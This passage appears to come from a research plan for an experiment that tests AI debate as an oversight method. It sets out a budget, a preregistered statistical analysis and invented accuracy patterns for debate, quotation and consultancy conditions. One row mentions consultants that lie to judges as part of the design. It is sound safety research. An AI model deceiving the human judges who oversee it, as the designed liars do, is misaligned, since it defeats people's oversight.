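**Cost.** Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of work for 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. The budget allows 10 minutes per judgement at $18 an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid. The platform fee and the price of using the model are assumptions.

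| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (12 people, 30 judgements each) | 60 | $1,080 |
| Training (90 people, 24 judgements each) | 360 | $6,480 |
| Main test (72 people, 30 judgements each) | 360 | $6,480 |
| Answers with no help (1,200, at one minute each) | 20 | $360 |
| Answers with the full story (120, at 30 minutes each) | 60 | $1,080 |
| Bonuses under a proper scoring rule (average $0.50 per judgement in the main test) | | $1,080 |
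| Platform fee (one third of payments to participants) | | $5,520 |
| Model use | | $1,500 |
| Total | 860 | $23,580 |

This leaves out the researchers' time, which may well be the largest expense. A team with less money could drop the consultancy condition and have 48 judges assess 30 questions each in the other two. This would cut the number of judgements in the main test by a third and still give about 79 per cent power for the primary comparison.

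The primary test compares accuracy in the debate and quotation conditions, using a crossed random-effects model with terms for judges, questions and transcripts. The researchers report the difference in percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the software can't fit the full model, they simplify it in a preregistered order. As a check, they calculate the difference in accuracy for each of the 120 questions and test whether the average difference is zero. The comparison with consultancy and the comparison of Brier scores are secondary, and the researchers apply the Holm correction to those two tests.

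**Reading the results.** A non-significant difference does not show that the arguments are useless. The researchers can rule out a benefit of 8 points only if the whole confidence interval lies below 8. With a margin of error of 5.4 points, the estimated benefit would have to be below about 2.6 points. The accuracies in the table are invented to illustrate each pattern.

| Debate / quotations / consultancy | What it would mean |
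|---|---|
| 84 / 76 / 74 | Arguments help judges beyond the evidence they quote, and debate beats a single adviser. |
| 84 / 83 / 74 | Debate beats a single adviser, but the quotations account for most or all of its advantage. Showing judges both sides' evidence may be enough. |
| 84 / 76 / 83 | Arguments help, but an opponent adds little. The researchers should check whether judges did well in consultancy only because the consultants lied badly. |
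| 76 / 84 / 74 | Arguments mislead judges who would have done better with the evidence alone. |
| 80 / 76 / 74 | The result is inconclusive. The interval for debate's advantage over quotations runs from about −1 to 9 points, so it includes both no benefit and a useful one. |
| 61 / 60 / 60, with 60 for judges who had no help | Nothing helps. The quotations may be poor, or short quotations may be unable to settle these questions. |
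| 91 / 90 / 90, with a ceiling of 92 | The questions are too easy to separate the conditions, even if one procedure is better on harder ones. |

If the result is inconclusive, the team could preregister a second study with new questions, base its size on the width of the first study's interval, and publish the combined estimate whatever it turns out to be. Adding judges to the first study until the difference becomes significant would be a mistake.
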